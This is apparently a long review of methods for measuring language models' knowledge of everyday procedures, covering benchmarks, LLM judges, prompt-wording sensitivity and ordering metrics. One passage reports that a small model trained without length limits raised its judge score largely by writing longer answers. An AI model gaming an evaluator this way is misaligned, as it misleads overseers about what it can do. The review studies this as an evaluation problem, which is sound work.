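Of the 3,252 scripts that Sakaguchi and colleagues used for training, 67.6% were simple chains and the rest branched somewhere. Branching may be more common in longer scripts, which have more opportunities to branch.

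People largely agree about which orders matter. When they drew arrows to order a supplied set of events, the arrows matched the reference with an F1 score of 89.28 out of 100. F1 combines the fraction of a person's arrows that are in the reference with the fraction of the reference's arrows that the person drew. The score is somewhat inflated because the researchers had dropped any script on which two workers' arrows matched each other with a score below 65.

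Sancheti and Rudinger acknowledge that they ignored partial order. Some cooks mix the wet ingredients first and others the dry ones, and the oven can heat while someone makes the batter, but the models had to put all the events in a single list. Sancheti and Rudinger generated several scripts for each scenario and averaged the scores. Averaging reduces random variation, but a valid order that none of the references uses still scores lower than it should. Their human rating of order handles this better, because a person can see that two events could happen in either order.

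With a graph of required orders, a program could do the same, marking a list wrong only if an event came before something it depends on. But someone has to build the graph first, and the program has to recognise that "purchase a ticket" and "buy ticket" are the same event.

### Looking for critical failures

How2Score, which Chang and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses a language model as a judge instead of comparing wording. The judge receives the goal, a reference procedure from the web and the procedure to be scored. It lists any critical failures, and the procedure passes only if it has none.

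A failure can be a missing action, a harmful extra action, a contradiction, or steps too vague to follow. The judge's instructions describe the reference as reliable but not the only valid method, and allow changes of order that don't affect the outcome, practical additions such as storing the leftovers, and steps that another step implies. In principle, these allowances handle both paraphrase and partial order.

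The score for a whole test is the fraction of procedures that pass:

Score(D) = (1/|D|) × Σ I[J(g, R, S\*, Ŝ) = no failure]

D is the set of test items, and |D| is its size. For each item, J is the judge's verdict given the goal g, the list of resources R, the reference steps S\* and the model's steps Ŝ. I is 1 if the verdict is "no failure" and 0 otherwise.

Whether a failure is critical is partly a matter of opinion, so Chang and colleagues checked how well people agreed. They used Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. In pilot rounds with 300 judgments, alpha was 0.273. They improved the training material, gave candidates a qualifying test and kept the three who had understood the task best. These three reached 0.593 on 200 procedures, but alpha fell to 0.307 when they also had to agree on where the first failure occurred. So trained people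 can often agree that a procedure has a critical failure but disagree about where the first one occurs, and people without the training might not agree that there is one.

Five commercial models matched the majority of the three annotators on 76.5% to 83.0% of the procedures, and GPT 5 scored highest. Individual annotators matched the others 84.7% to 88.5% of the time, so GPT 5 came close to human agreement. To make scoring cheaper and repeatable, Chang and colleagues trained an open model with 8 billion parameters on about 73,000 of GPT 5's judgments. That model matched the human majority on 80.5% of the procedures.

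The judge passed about 20% of the procedures that people had failed, and failed about 19% of those that people had passed. These rates can't hold for every model, because if the judge passed a fifth of all bad procedures, no model could score much below 20%, and the smallest ones score 6% or less. The judge presumably rejects clearly bad procedures and makes most of its mistakes on borderline ones, which are more common with better models.

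### Scores by model

How2Bench, the test that Chang and colleagues built around this score, has 7,000 procedures, 500 from each of 14 topics. The table gives the percentage that the 8-billion-parameter judge passed. The number in an open model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 1B | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| Olmo 2 32B | 35.5 | 40.6 |
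| Olmo 3 7B | 24.9 | 30.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 38.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 32.0 | 29.7 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35.5 | 35.3 |
| Qwen 3 32B | – | 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | 56.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 64.3 |
| GPT 5 | – | 68.0 |

Larger models do better within each family, and commercial models do better than open ones. Newer models have replaced all three commercial models, so 68% does not indicate the current limit.

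Instruction tuning makes surprisingly little difference to How2Bench scores. It adds about five points for the larger Olmo models and nothing for the smallest, and the Qwen models do no better with it. Every How2Bench prompt contains three worked examples, about cushioning a door latch, building a tabletop sand garden and pairing a stylus with a tablet, so the test is not zero-shot. The examples show base models, which have no special tendency to follow requests, what kind of list to write, and so provide much of what instruction tuning would otherwise add. The small gap suggests that most of the knowledge the test measures is already in the base model.

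The prompt also gives the exact number of steps and a list of resources taken from the reference. Chang and colleagues included these to make outputs easier to compare, and they say that real users don't supply them. The resources can reveal much of the answer. For selling a share in an apartment, they are a notary, a notarial document, a letter with a list of contents, and a receipt. Someone who had never heard of the procedure could guess about half of it from this list. A model asked only how to sell the share would have to think of the notary and the receipt itself, so its How2Bench score probably overstates how well it would answer a bare request.

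Subject matter also affects the scores. Qwen 3 8B, when allowed to reason before answering, passed 59.6% of the procedures on education and jobs but only 25.8% of the industrial ones. It passed 42.2% of those on food and dining, the topic closest to baking a cake, against 38.5% overall. A single average over the 14 topics is therefore a poor measure of how well a model handles everyday scripts.

### Errors in each direction

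BLEU's main error with a capable model is probably scoring it too low, because such a model can word a step in many ways and put the steps in many acceptable orders. How2Score removes much of that error but introduces others.

The all-or-nothing rule, under which a procedure passes only if every step is right, penalizes long procedures. Suppose a model gets each step right 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It would pass 77% of five-step procedures but only 46% of fifteen-step ones, although it knows the steps equally well in both. The results are consistent with this. Across seven models, each additional step cut the odds of passing by about 20%, after allowing for topic, resources and length of answer. Longer procedures may also be harder in themselves. The rule makes sense for someone who wants to follow the instructions, since a cake without flour is a failure however good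 the other steps are, but it is a harsh measure of how much a model knows.

Scores more clearly underestimate what a model knows when it refuses to answer. One test item calls for a laboratory procedure for copying and repairing a ring of DNA. GPT 5 declined to give step-by-step instructions and described the process in general terms. The judge recorded three critical failures, but the answer reflects caution and, if anything, suggests that the model knew the procedure.

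The same item shows how hard it is to tell an acceptable answer from one that is too vague. The reference gives temperatures and times for the heating program. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote only that the program should have "appropriate cycling conditions", and passed. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that it should be "optimized for whole plasmid amplification and nick repair", and failed for not giving the details. Neither answer gives a temperature, so either the first should have failed or the second should have passed.

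The prompt probably contributed to the problem, because it asked for each step as one concise sentence with one main action, which leaves little room for temperatures even if the model could supply them. The fixed number of steps and the resource list can also cause problems. In a failed procedure for glazed nuts, which had to have eight steps, the model included covering the cooled nuts with waxed paper "to maintain crispness", then added two more steps for letting them set and checking that they were dry. In the reference, the nuts cool on the waxed paper. The model seems to have been finding a use for every listed resource and filling the remaining steps.

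Chang and colleagues limited the length of answers because, in early experiments, rewriting a procedure in more words could raise its score even when they tried to add no information. Some of this effect remains in the final test. An answer that is 10% longer, relative to the reference, has roughly 10% to 20% higher odds of passing. For a model that passes 50% of the time, that means passing about 54% of the time.

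When length is not limited, longer answers can score much higher. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen 3 8B to score well without limiting the length of its answers, which grew to about one and a half times the length of the references. It scored 67.0, almost the same as GPT 5. A version that was also rewarded for keeping to the length of the references scored 48.6. Part of the difference could reflect better answers, since a longer answer has room for details such as the oven temperature, but it seems unlikely that a small model caught up with GPT 5 on procedures by writing more.

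The choice of judge matters just as much. On the same answers from Qwen 3 4B, the small judge gave a score of 30.3, GPT 5 gave 27.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 15.7. The ranking of models, however, hardly depends on the judge. Chang and colleagues rescored the commercial models with four judges and got the same order every time, with no sign that a judge favoured models from its own family. How2Score can therefore support a claim that one model writes better procedures than another, but not a claim that a model knows 30% of them, because that percentage depends on the judge.

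## Changing the wording of the prompt and adding examples

If GPT-2 wrote bad cake scripts because the prompt was unclear, a clearer prompt should produce better ones. Sancheti and Rudinger scored seven forms of the prompt on all 40 DeScript scenarios, split at random into eight groups of five. The table gives the average BLEU score (overlap with human sequences, here out of 100) for GPT-2 without fine-tuning, and the standard deviation across the eight groups.

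| Prompt, for baking a cake | Average BLEU | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| "here is an ordered sequence of events that occur when you bake a cake:" | 6.2 | 6.6 |
| "here is a sequence of events that happen while baking a cake:" | 5.4 | 2.8 |
| "baking a cake:" | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| "these are the things that happen when you bake a cake:" | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| "describe baking a cake in small sequences of short sentences:" | 3.2 | 3.6 |
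| the scenario between two invented markers | 3.1 | 5.2 |
| the same, with more markers around each event | 3.1 | 5.2 |

The best form scored twice as high as the worst, but the 3.1-point gap is smaller than most of the standard deviations. With eight groups, the standard error of each average is its standard deviation divided by √8, or about 2.3 for the best form and 1.8 for the worst. If the errors in the two averages were independent, the gap would be about one standard error of the difference, and chance often produces gaps of that size. Every form was scored on the same scenarios, so comparing them group by group might be more conclusive, but the study gives only averages.

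Several of the standard deviations are also larger than the averages. Since BLEU can't fall below zero, a few groups must have scored far above the rest. For example, one group at 16 and seven at about 1.3 would give an average of 3.1 and a standard deviation of 5.2. Some of the differences in the table may therefore depend on a few scenarios.

The two lowest-scoring prompt forms use markers that Sancheti and Rudinger invented for their later training experiments, and these markers mean nothing to a model without that training. But the plain English request to "describe baking a cake" scored only 0.1 points higher. With every wording, GPT-2 scored far lower before that training than after it.

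The results for BART after training are better evidence of sensitivity to the prompt. The model scored 20.8 with "these are the things that happen" and 11.7 with "an ordered sequence of events", a gap of about four standard errors. It did worst with the wording on which untrained GPT-2 scored highest.

### Supplying the first two events

Some prompts supplied the first events, such as "get a cake mix", which changed both the detail and the style of GPT-2's output. It then wrote short commands like those in DeScript instead of full sentences such as "The cake is cooled". This change in style would raise its BLEU score even if the events were no better.

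DeScript's sequences have 5 to 16 events, so a prompt that supplies the first two gives the model between an eighth and two fifths of the answer. It also supplies the part that GPT-2 had got wrong by starting with a cake that was already baked. A fair score would count only the events that the model added, though the better start would improve those too.

Sancheti and Rudinger don't specify whether the prompts behind the BLEU scores included any events. The two marker forms have identical scores, which suggests that the prompts included none, because without events the two forms are almost the same text.

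### Searching for better wordings

Researchers had already run into this problem with single facts. *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019) turned facts into sentences with a blank, such as "Dante was born in ___", and counted a model as knowing a fact if it gave the right word the highest probability. BERT-large, a model trained to fill in missing words, correctly completed the sentences for 32.3% of about 34,000 facts from the database Wikidata and 19.2% of about 11,500 commonsense facts.

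"Language Models as Knowledge Bases?" used one handwritten template for each type of Wikidata fact, such as a person's birthplace. Other templates sometimes worked better, so the paper describes its scores as a lower bound on what the models knew. The commonsense score was probably also too low because only one word counted as correct. BERT-large's top prediction for what birds have was "wings", but the expected answer was "feathers". For what a pond is for, it predicted "swimming" instead of "fish".

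Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?*, searched for better templates automatically. They found Wikipedia sentences that mentioned both halves of a known fact and made templates from the words connecting them. They also paraphrased templates by translating them into German and back. Some small changes had large effects. Replacing "plays in" with "plays at" in a template about athletes' positions raised accuracy by 23.2 points, and replacing "is affiliated with the ___ religion" with "who converted to ___" in another template raised accuracy by 60 points. The table shows the percentage of Wikidata facts that two sizes of BERT got right overall.

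| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-written template per type of fact | 31.1 | 32.3 |
| Best single template | 34.1 | 39.4 |
| Weighted combination of templates | 39.6 | 43.9 |
| Correct with at least one template | 52.6 | 56.1 |

Jiang and colleagues chose the templates and weights on a separate set of facts, so the gains in the second and third rows are not a result of picking those that happened to work on the test. But some of the gain may have come from new templates that steered the model towards common answers, rather than from better recall. Always giving the most common answer for each type of fact would score 22.0%. When the researchers gave every distinct answer equal weight, the combined templates raised BERT-base only from 22.8% to 26.6%.

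The largest gains came where the hand-written template was complicated or used uncommon phrasing. "Describe baking a cake in small sequences of short sentences" is odd wording, and probably few texts followed it with a list of steps. GPT-2 might have done better with phrases taken from the introductions to real instructions than with any of the seven forms.

### Wording and format in current models

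Instruction tuning, which trains chatbots on requests in many different wordings, may reduce their sensitivity to phrasing but hasn't removed it. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that instruction-tuned models still do worse on valid instructions when the phrasing is new to them. The largest published effects come from older models. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), Sclar and colleagues found that changes of format, such as spacing or punctuation, could move LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy on a task by up to 76 points. For GPT-3.5, the median spread over 53 tasks was 6.4 points, which is a better guide to the usual effect.

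Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, tested newer models on six sets of multiple-choice questions. They made several kinds of change that did not alter the right answer, and recorded the accuracy lost under the worst change of each kind. The table gives the average loss across the six sets, in percentage points, for prompts without examples.

| Model | Typos, spacing and other word-level changes | Stray characters at the start or end | Paraphrases |
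|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing made little difference to any of these models except GPT-5. Romanou and colleagues suggest that the models may be robust to it, or that GPT-4o, which wrote the paraphrases, made the questions easier by standardising the language. Random variation somewhat inflates the other losses, because each is the worst of several results and each test ran only once. Still, a loss of 21.6 points from changes such as a stray quotation mark or line break is too large to ignore, because these changes have nothing to do with what a model knows.

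Small effects can also change which model looks best. A single change altered the ranking of six open models in 63% of cases.

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) that much of the apparent sensitivity to prompt wording comes from rigid scoring. They gave seven models the same questions in 12 different templates. On a set of school science questions, Gemma-2, a small open model from Google, scored from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 points, under a method that compared the probabilities of the answer options. When another language model read Gemma-2's written answers and judged whether they were correct, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. Gemma-2 had been giving much the same answers throughout, and the rigid method had missed many of them.

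On mathematics problems, Hua and colleagues found that a rule-based scorer that recognised equivalent expressions was about as stable as a language model judge. BLEU is a more rigid scorer, so a prompt that leads to full sentences instead of short commands may lower a script's score without making the script worse. Judging GPT-2's outputs from all seven prompt forms by the events they describe would show how much of the spread in scores comes from style.

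However, individual answers can change even when the average is stable. Hua and colleagues had people check the answers to 50 questions from each of six test sets. For 73% of the questions, the answers were either right under all 12 templates or wrong under all 12. For the rest, whether the answer was right depended on the template, but the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

Some of those differences could have been random, since a model may give different answers to the same prompt. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* by giving four models seven equivalent wordings of each question and sampling five answers to each wording. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, answers to different wordings differed in correctness more often than answers to the same wording. For example, on questions that invite common misconceptions, two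 answers from Qwen 3 8B differed in correctness 6.6% of the time with the same wording and 17.2% of the time with different wordings.

Rigid scoring explains much of the variation in average scores across prompt wordings, but wording still determines whether a model gets some questions right. These tests mostly have short answers, but wording can affect a ten-event script in more ways, such as where the list starts and how finely it divides the activity.

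### What an example can supply

Adding a worked example usually changes the output more than rewording the prompt does. A script for riding a bus, placed before a request for a cake script, shows the model the format and the level of detail, such as whether "pay the fare" is one event or three. It contains almost no information about making cakes, so if the cake script improves, the first answer probably didn't show all of the model's knowledge.

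Models sometimes know the answer to a question and fail only because they are unfamiliar with its format. Janeiro, Videau and colleagues (2026) found in *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* that small models given multiple-choice questions without examples failed several that they had answered correctly in their own words. The researchers treated this as a problem with the test format and included five examples in all their later prompts.

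Tests that include examples are still sensitive to formatting, though. Romanou and colleagues found that model rankings were generally more stable with examples, but that even with examples, stray characters around the prompt could lower scores by as much as 27 points. *EvalSafetyGap* also describes format sensitivity as persisting when researchers add more examples.

An example from a related activity, such as baking bread, also supplies content. Huang and colleagues deliberately retrieved the most similar example for each household task. This is a sensible way to get a good plan, but it makes it harder to tell what the model already knew. Prompts about facts can supply content too. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes experiments in which adding relevant passages to the prompt significantly raised BERT's scores. When a model finds an answer in a passage, its score is evidence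 of reading comprehension rather than of remembering the fact.

Language models can use even a short hint in the prompt as information about the answer. Lei and Cooper (2026), in *Elicitation Matters*, gave models a few points from an unknown mathematical curve and asked them to predict others. Naming the right type of curve improved the predictions, and naming the wrong type made them worse, although the points stayed the same.

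The same approach could show how an example helps a model write a script. Researchers could ask for a cake script after giving the model a bus script, a bread script, or a bread script with its events in the wrong order. If all three examples helped equally, the benefit would probably come from their format and level of detail. If only the correctly ordered bread script helped, the model would probably be using its content.

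### Best prompt, average or spread

Once researchers have tried several prompts, they have to decide which score to report. Faghih and colleagues start from the fraction A of equivalent wordings under which a model succeeds on a given question. The average of A over all questions is the chance of success with a random question and a random wording. For k wordings chosen at random, two other averages are useful:

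Chance that at least one succeeds = average of 1 − (1 − A)^k

Chance that all succeed = average of A^k

Suppose one model writes good scripts for half of the scenarios under every wording and fails on the rest, while another has an independent 50% chance of writing a good script for any scenario under any wording. Both average 50%. With five wordings, the first model succeeds at least once on 50% of scenarios, and on those it succeeds every time. The second succeeds at least once on about 97% of scenarios but every time on only about 3%. The second model seems to know more scripts, but the first is more dependable.

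Models with nearly equal average scores can differ in how much their results depend on the wording of the prompt. On a broad set of exam questions, the averages of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B were within 0.1 points of each other. Llama 3 was 10.0 points ahead when a model had to answer a question correctly under all five wordings, but 9.3 points behind when one wording was enough. In 53% of 118 pairs of models with nearly equal averages, the better model under one of these measures was the worse model under the other.

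When a study tries many wordings of each problem, the shares solved in every wording and in at least one are easy to misread. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026), in *The Wording Effect*, tried about 20 rewordings per problem. Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, solved 93.4% of school mathematics problems in their original wording, 99.2% in at least one wording and only 38.2% in all of them. The share solved in every wording can be low even when a model is usually right. A model with an independent 95.5% chance of solving each of 21 versions would solve all of them only 38% of the time. The share solved in at least one wording can be high even when a model is guessing. On questions with four options, someone who guessed afresh each time would get at least one of 20 attempts right more than 99% of the time.

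Luck is less of a problem with scripts, which are too long to get right by guessing. One good script under any wording is therefore strong evidence that the model knows the sequence, if the scoring is reliable. But Chang and colleagues' judge passed about 20% of the procedures that people had rejected. If those errors were independent, a model that wrote five bad versions of a procedure would have a 67% chance of getting at least one past the judge.

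Choosing the best prompt by its test score has a similar flaw, because chance has usually raised the highest of several noisy scores. Sancheti and Rudinger's seven forms averaged 4.1, with a typical standard error of 1.7. If all seven were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would still be expected to score about 6.4 by chance. The actual best scored 6.2. Chance may explain less of its lead than this suggests, because all the forms were tested on the same scenarios, so their errors were probably not independent. Even so, 6.2 probably overstates what GPT-2 can do with a good prompt.

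Janeiro and colleagues tested the effect of such selection on multiple-choice questions. When they replaced only the correct option with the paraphrase to which the model gave the highest probability, accuracy rose by about 8 to 14 points. When they replaced only the wrong options in this way, accuracy fell by about 12 or 13 points. They concluded that every option should get its best wording, so that the right answer has no special advantage.

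The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of scenarios and report its score on another, as Jiang and colleagues did with facts. With DeScript, researchers could choose the prompt on 20 scenarios and test it on the other 20. The result would not be purely zero-shot, because researchers would have used the human sequences for the first 20 to pick the prompt. *True Few-Shot Learning with Language Models* (2021) examines how much even a little selection of this kind affects results.

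The figure to emphasise depends on the question. The score from a prompt chosen on separate scenarios gives the best estimate of how much a model knows, the average over reasonable wordings is closer to what a user would get, and the spread across wordings shows whether a small difference between two models is meaningful. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends publishing at least the exact template, the text generation settings, the rule for ordering items, the number of prompts tried and how their scores were combined. Studies of scripts should also report whether the prompt supplied any events and whether those events counted towards the score.

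### When a new prompt doesn't help

Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?*, switched the language of the prompt, a bigger change than rewording it. About 30 million people in Nigeria speak Igbo. The questions covered subjects such as funerals, food and etiquette, including how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into five pieces. A model might have learned the answers but produce them only when prompted in Igbo, since people who write about these customs may do so in that language.

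Eight models answered 59 questions in a few sentences each, and a native speaker rated the cultural accuracy of every answer from 0 to 2. The ratings of six models did not differ significantly between English prompts and prompts that mixed English with Igbo. Several models wrote worse Igbo than English, so the switch affected their fluency more than their measured knowledge. Uzor and colleagues conclude that most of the models lacked the knowledge in either language.

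That is a reasonable reading, but the test was poorly suited to detecting a loss. The ratings were already close to zero in English, where only 4% of all answers were correct, and there was only one rater. Multiple-choice accuracy on the full set of 296 questions started much higher and fell significantly for all eight models.

However, a large improvement would have been visible despite the low starting point, as it was for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which averaged 0.24 in English, 0.58 with the mixed prompts and 0.78 entirely in Igbo. The English prompts had greatly underestimated what that model could recall. Llama 3.1 8B got significantly worse, largely because its answers in Igbo became repetitive and incoherent.

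## Tests that supply the events

A model that has to write a script can fail at the writing, however a researcher words the prompt. Tests that supply the events avoid this problem by asking the model to pick out the events that belong to a scenario, find one that doesn't, or put a shuffled list in order. A program can mark most of the answers without comparing wording, and the tests also suit models that can't produce a list at all. But the model has to understand a less natural question and answer it in a fixed form.

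### Three questions for BERT

BERT fills gaps in text, so it can't write out a script for baking a cake. In *Probing Script Knowledge from Pre-Trained Models*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) therefore divided script knowledge into three questions that BERT could answer. They combined DeScript with two similar collections, using 98 scenarios for training and 39 for development. They then tested the smaller version of BERT on another 60 scenarios, each with one human-written script.

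One test measured whether BERT could match events to a scenario. It put a blank between the scenario and a candidate event, as in "clean laundry ___ gather dirty clothes", and compared the probabilities of "include" and "except". The candidates came from all the test scripts mixed together. Another test looked for the first event of a script by joining the scenario to each candidate with "start with" and scoring every combination. A third test put a blank between two events, compared the probabilities of "before" and "after", and built a full sequence from the results.

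The table gives the results out of 100. Recall is the share of correct events that BERT accepted, precision is the share of accepted events that were correct, and the F-score combines the two. The order score depends on the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both BERT's sequence and the human one. In the last two rows, training adjusted a learned prompt, a set of numbers placed in the input alongside the words.

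| What training changed | Belongs: recall | Belongs: precision | Belongs: F-score | First event | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.44 | 0.64 | 1.17 | 18.33 | 63.79 |
| BERT | 33.83 | 44.71 | 38.51 | 21.66 | 62.87 |
| BERT and the prompt | 31.16 | 56.24 | 40.10 | 20.00 | 63.62 |
| Only the prompt | 98.69 | 0.52 | 1.03 | 28.33 | 66.02 |

Jin and colleagues conclude that BERT has learned the typical order of events well but has barely learned which events belong to a script or come first. When they combined the three tasks to build whole scripts, overlap with the human versions rose from 4.8 without training to 28.7 with fine-tuning. They take this as evidence that BERT had some script knowledge before fine-tuning but "requires external probes" to bring it out.

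Fine-tuning can't show whether BERT already knew which events belong in a sequence, because it may have taught BERT that knowledge. Tuning only the prompt is a better test because it leaves BERT itself unchanged. With the tuned prompt, BERT accepted nearly all the correct events, but it also accepted about 190 wrong ones for each correct one, which amounts to accepting almost everything. Its F-score was no better than before. The study therefore doesn't show that BERT had this knowledge before fine-tuning.

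It doesn't show that the knowledge was missing either. The training data had about 100 wrong candidates for each correct one, so a prompt that made BERT reject everything would have been right about 99% of the time. The tuned prompt made BERT accept nearly everything, which suggests that the tuning failed. The handwritten prompt was also poorly worded, since people don't write "clean laundry include gather dirty clothes". And if BERT preferred "include" to "except" for both correct and wrong events, the F-score doesn't reflect whether it found "include" more probable for the correct ones. Ranking the candidates by that probability would have shown whether it did.

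The figures for the first event mean little. With 60 scenarios, 18.33% is 11 correct answers, 21.66% is 13 and 28.33% is 17, and chance could easily produce differences of that size. The scores also came from a layer added to BERT, and that layer's weights were presumably random before training.

The order scores hardly changed with training. BERT may already have known the order, as Jin and colleagues believe, or the measure may be insensitive. If someone shuffles ten events at random, the longest series still in the right relative order has 4.3 events on average. Words that recur throughout a script, such as "put" and "the", would raise a shuffled list's score further. BERT's 64 is probably better than random, but the study doesn't report a score for shuffled lists, so it is hard to tell by how much.

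### Five tasks from the same procedures

StepBench, which Rahmani and colleagues released in October 2026, makes it possible to compare choosing, ordering and writing on the same material. Its 6,885 procedures from wikiHow are short, with a median of four steps and about seven words per step. Each one provides five tasks:

- choose the last step from a list of options
- choose a missing step from a list of options
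- find the step that the researchers replaced with a wrong one
- put the shuffled steps in order
- write the next step

In a separate test, the model receives only the goal and has to write the whole plan. None of the prompts contains a worked example. A program marks the first four tasks by exact match, and a language model trained as a judge checks the written steps and plans for critical failures. Random guessing would score 25% on the two multiple-choice tasks.

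Rahmani and colleagues tested 12 models, two of them with two settings. The table shows how some of these models scored, in percent, on restoring the reference order and on writing a plan.

| Model | Restored the reference order | Wrote a plan without a critical failure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63.0 | 92.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.7 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 48.6 | 73.8 |
| Command A | 44.3 | 67.4 |
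| Qwen3 14B | 45.3 | 66.2 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct (2507) | 35.2 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3 4B | 38.0 | 11.2 |

All but one of the models did much better at writing a plan than at ordering steps they had been given. This is surprising, because writing a plan requires thinking of the steps as well as ordering them. GPT-5.6 Sol, the best model at both, wrote an acceptable plan for 92.1% of the goals but restored the reference order for only 63.0%.

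Some scores also depend on when wikiHow published the procedures. On the 214 procedures from 2026, scores for choosing and detecting steps barely changed. But after adjustments for topic and length, average scores fell by 8.3 points for restoring the order, 7.5 for writing the next step and 16.2 for whole plans, and every model did worse on all three.

One possible reason is that the models had memorised some of the older articles, but that should also have helped them choose missing steps, and those scores hardly changed. The newer goals are also shorter, averaging 7.1 words against 10.6, so they give a writer less information. When Rahmani and colleagues matched the two sets by length of goal instead of length of procedure, plan scores fell even more, by 19.7 points, though the older set has very few short goals. The cause is unclear, but 92.1% is evidently not a fixed measure of GPT-5.6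 Sol's ability.

### One correct order out of several

Much of the gap between ordering and writing comes from the scoring, because the judge accepts harmless changes of order and the ordering task doesn't. If two neighbouring steps in a procedure can go in either order, even a model that always gives a valid order will miss the reference order about half the time. With two such pairs, it will miss it three times out of four.

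Longer procedures offer more chances for this to happen. GPT-5.6 Sol restored the order of 86.8% of two-step procedures but only 33.1% of those with nine or more steps. Its partial-agreement score, based on how many changes would turn one order into the other, fell much less, from 86.8 to 76.6. A random order of nine steps would match the reference once in 362,880 attempts, so the model needs a lot of knowledge to reach 33.1%. Exact matching alone can't establish how many of the other 66.9% are real mistakes.

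Some topics also had high ordering scores but relatively few valid plans, or the reverse. Averaged over all the models, procedures for putty, dough and slime had the highest ordering score among the 20 largest categories, at 64%, but only 47% of the plans for them were valid. Personal hygiene had an ordering score of 45%, but 68% of its plans were valid. One possible reason is that making slime requires the right ingredients, but the order is fairly obvious once they are listed, while most people know how to wash but can do some of the steps in any order. Rahmani and colleagues caution that such differences could have other causes, including the length of the procedures.

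The reference order can also be wrong. GPT-4.1 edited the wikiHow steps, removing some as unnecessary and rearranging others. When people checked 200 of the edited procedures, they judged 81.5% correct. The faults could include missing or unnecessary steps as well as bad ordering, so this figure isn't an exact ceiling for the ordering task. But a perfect score would probably require a model to reproduce some of GPT-4.1's mistakes.

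Anika and Miah (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs' Reasoning Over Ordered Procedural Steps*, tried to avoid the problem by testing only recipes with a strict order. They took 5,000 recipes of six to eight steps, asked a Llama 3 model twice whether every step depended on the one before, and kept the 1,740 for which it answered yes both times. The filter didn't work very well. When the model explained why it kept a quinoa recipe, it referred to a blender that isn't in the recipe.

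Their main example, an apple and cheese casserole, also has a step that can move. The reference order is:

1. cream the butter and sugar and add the cheese
2. add the flour
3. put the apples in a buttered dish
4. spread the mixture over them
5. bake
6. serve

A cook could just as well begin with the apples. That order would put only three of the six steps in their reference positions, and so get 50% for accuracy. Anika and Miah also use a more forgiving measure, Kendall's tau, which compares every pair of steps:

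τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

Here n is the number of steps, C is the number of pairs in the same order as the reference, and D is the number in the opposite order. A perfect match scores 1 and a complete reversal scores −1. Starting with the apples reverses two of the casserole's 15 pairs, so τ is (13 − 2)/15, or 0.73. This is less harsh than 50%, but it still penalises a valid order.

The table gives both scores for the five models, first without examples and then with three worked examples in the prompt.

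| Model | Accuracy, no examples | Accuracy, three examples | τ, no examples | τ, three examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.83 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.29 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.59 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.63 | 0.64 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.92 | 0.88 |

A τ of 0.70 means that 85% of pairs are in the reference order. Without examples, Llama 3.1 8B therefore ordered most pairs correctly but put only a third of the steps in the right position. One misplaced step can shift all the others, so accuracy by position is a poor measure of what a model knows about order.

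Llama also improved the most with examples. The examples were three unrelated recipes, which can't teach it much about a casserole, so its score without examples probably understated its knowledge. But Qwen3 8B, the only one of the five models that reasoned before answering, did worse with examples.

Some published lists have no strict order to recover. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a language model put the steps of business processes in order, and the result was compared with a published catalogue. The average τ was 0.69 for managing customer service, which the study describes as sequential, but 0.25 for developing and managing products and services. A low score like the second may arise because the catalogue had to list the activities in some order, even if companies don't carry them out in that order.

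### Whether one step must precede another

A test that asks about one pair of steps at a time doesn't need a complete reference order. *CaT-BENCH* (Lal, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) asked models whether one step in a recipe must happen before or after another. Its 2,840 questions were based on 57 recipes that came with a graph of the dependencies between steps. Half of the questions were about pairs with a required order, and half were about pairs that a cook could do in either order.

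The models of the time did badly. Without examples, the highest F1 score was 0.60, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. GPT-4o scored 0.49. It correctly answered yes for 92% of the pairs with a required order, but also answered yes for 81% of the pairs without one. BERT with the tuned prompt also accepted most of its test items.

Lal and colleagues suspected that models relied on the order of the steps in the recipe. To check, they swapped pairs of independent steps and repeated the questions. The right answer was still no, but GPT-4o gave the same answer as before only 48% of the time. The swap wouldn't affect someone who knew why flour goes in before baking and why icing sugar can be added later.

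But GPT-4o knew more than its first score suggested. When the prompt asked for an answer followed by an explanation, its F1 rose from 0.49 to 0.70. A model writes its output in order, so the explanation could not have informed the answer before it, and asking for one must have changed how GPT-4o answered. Asking it to reason before answering helped less, raising the score to 0.60. Five examples from similar recipes raised it to 0.68. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model trained to reason at length, reached 0.80 without examples.

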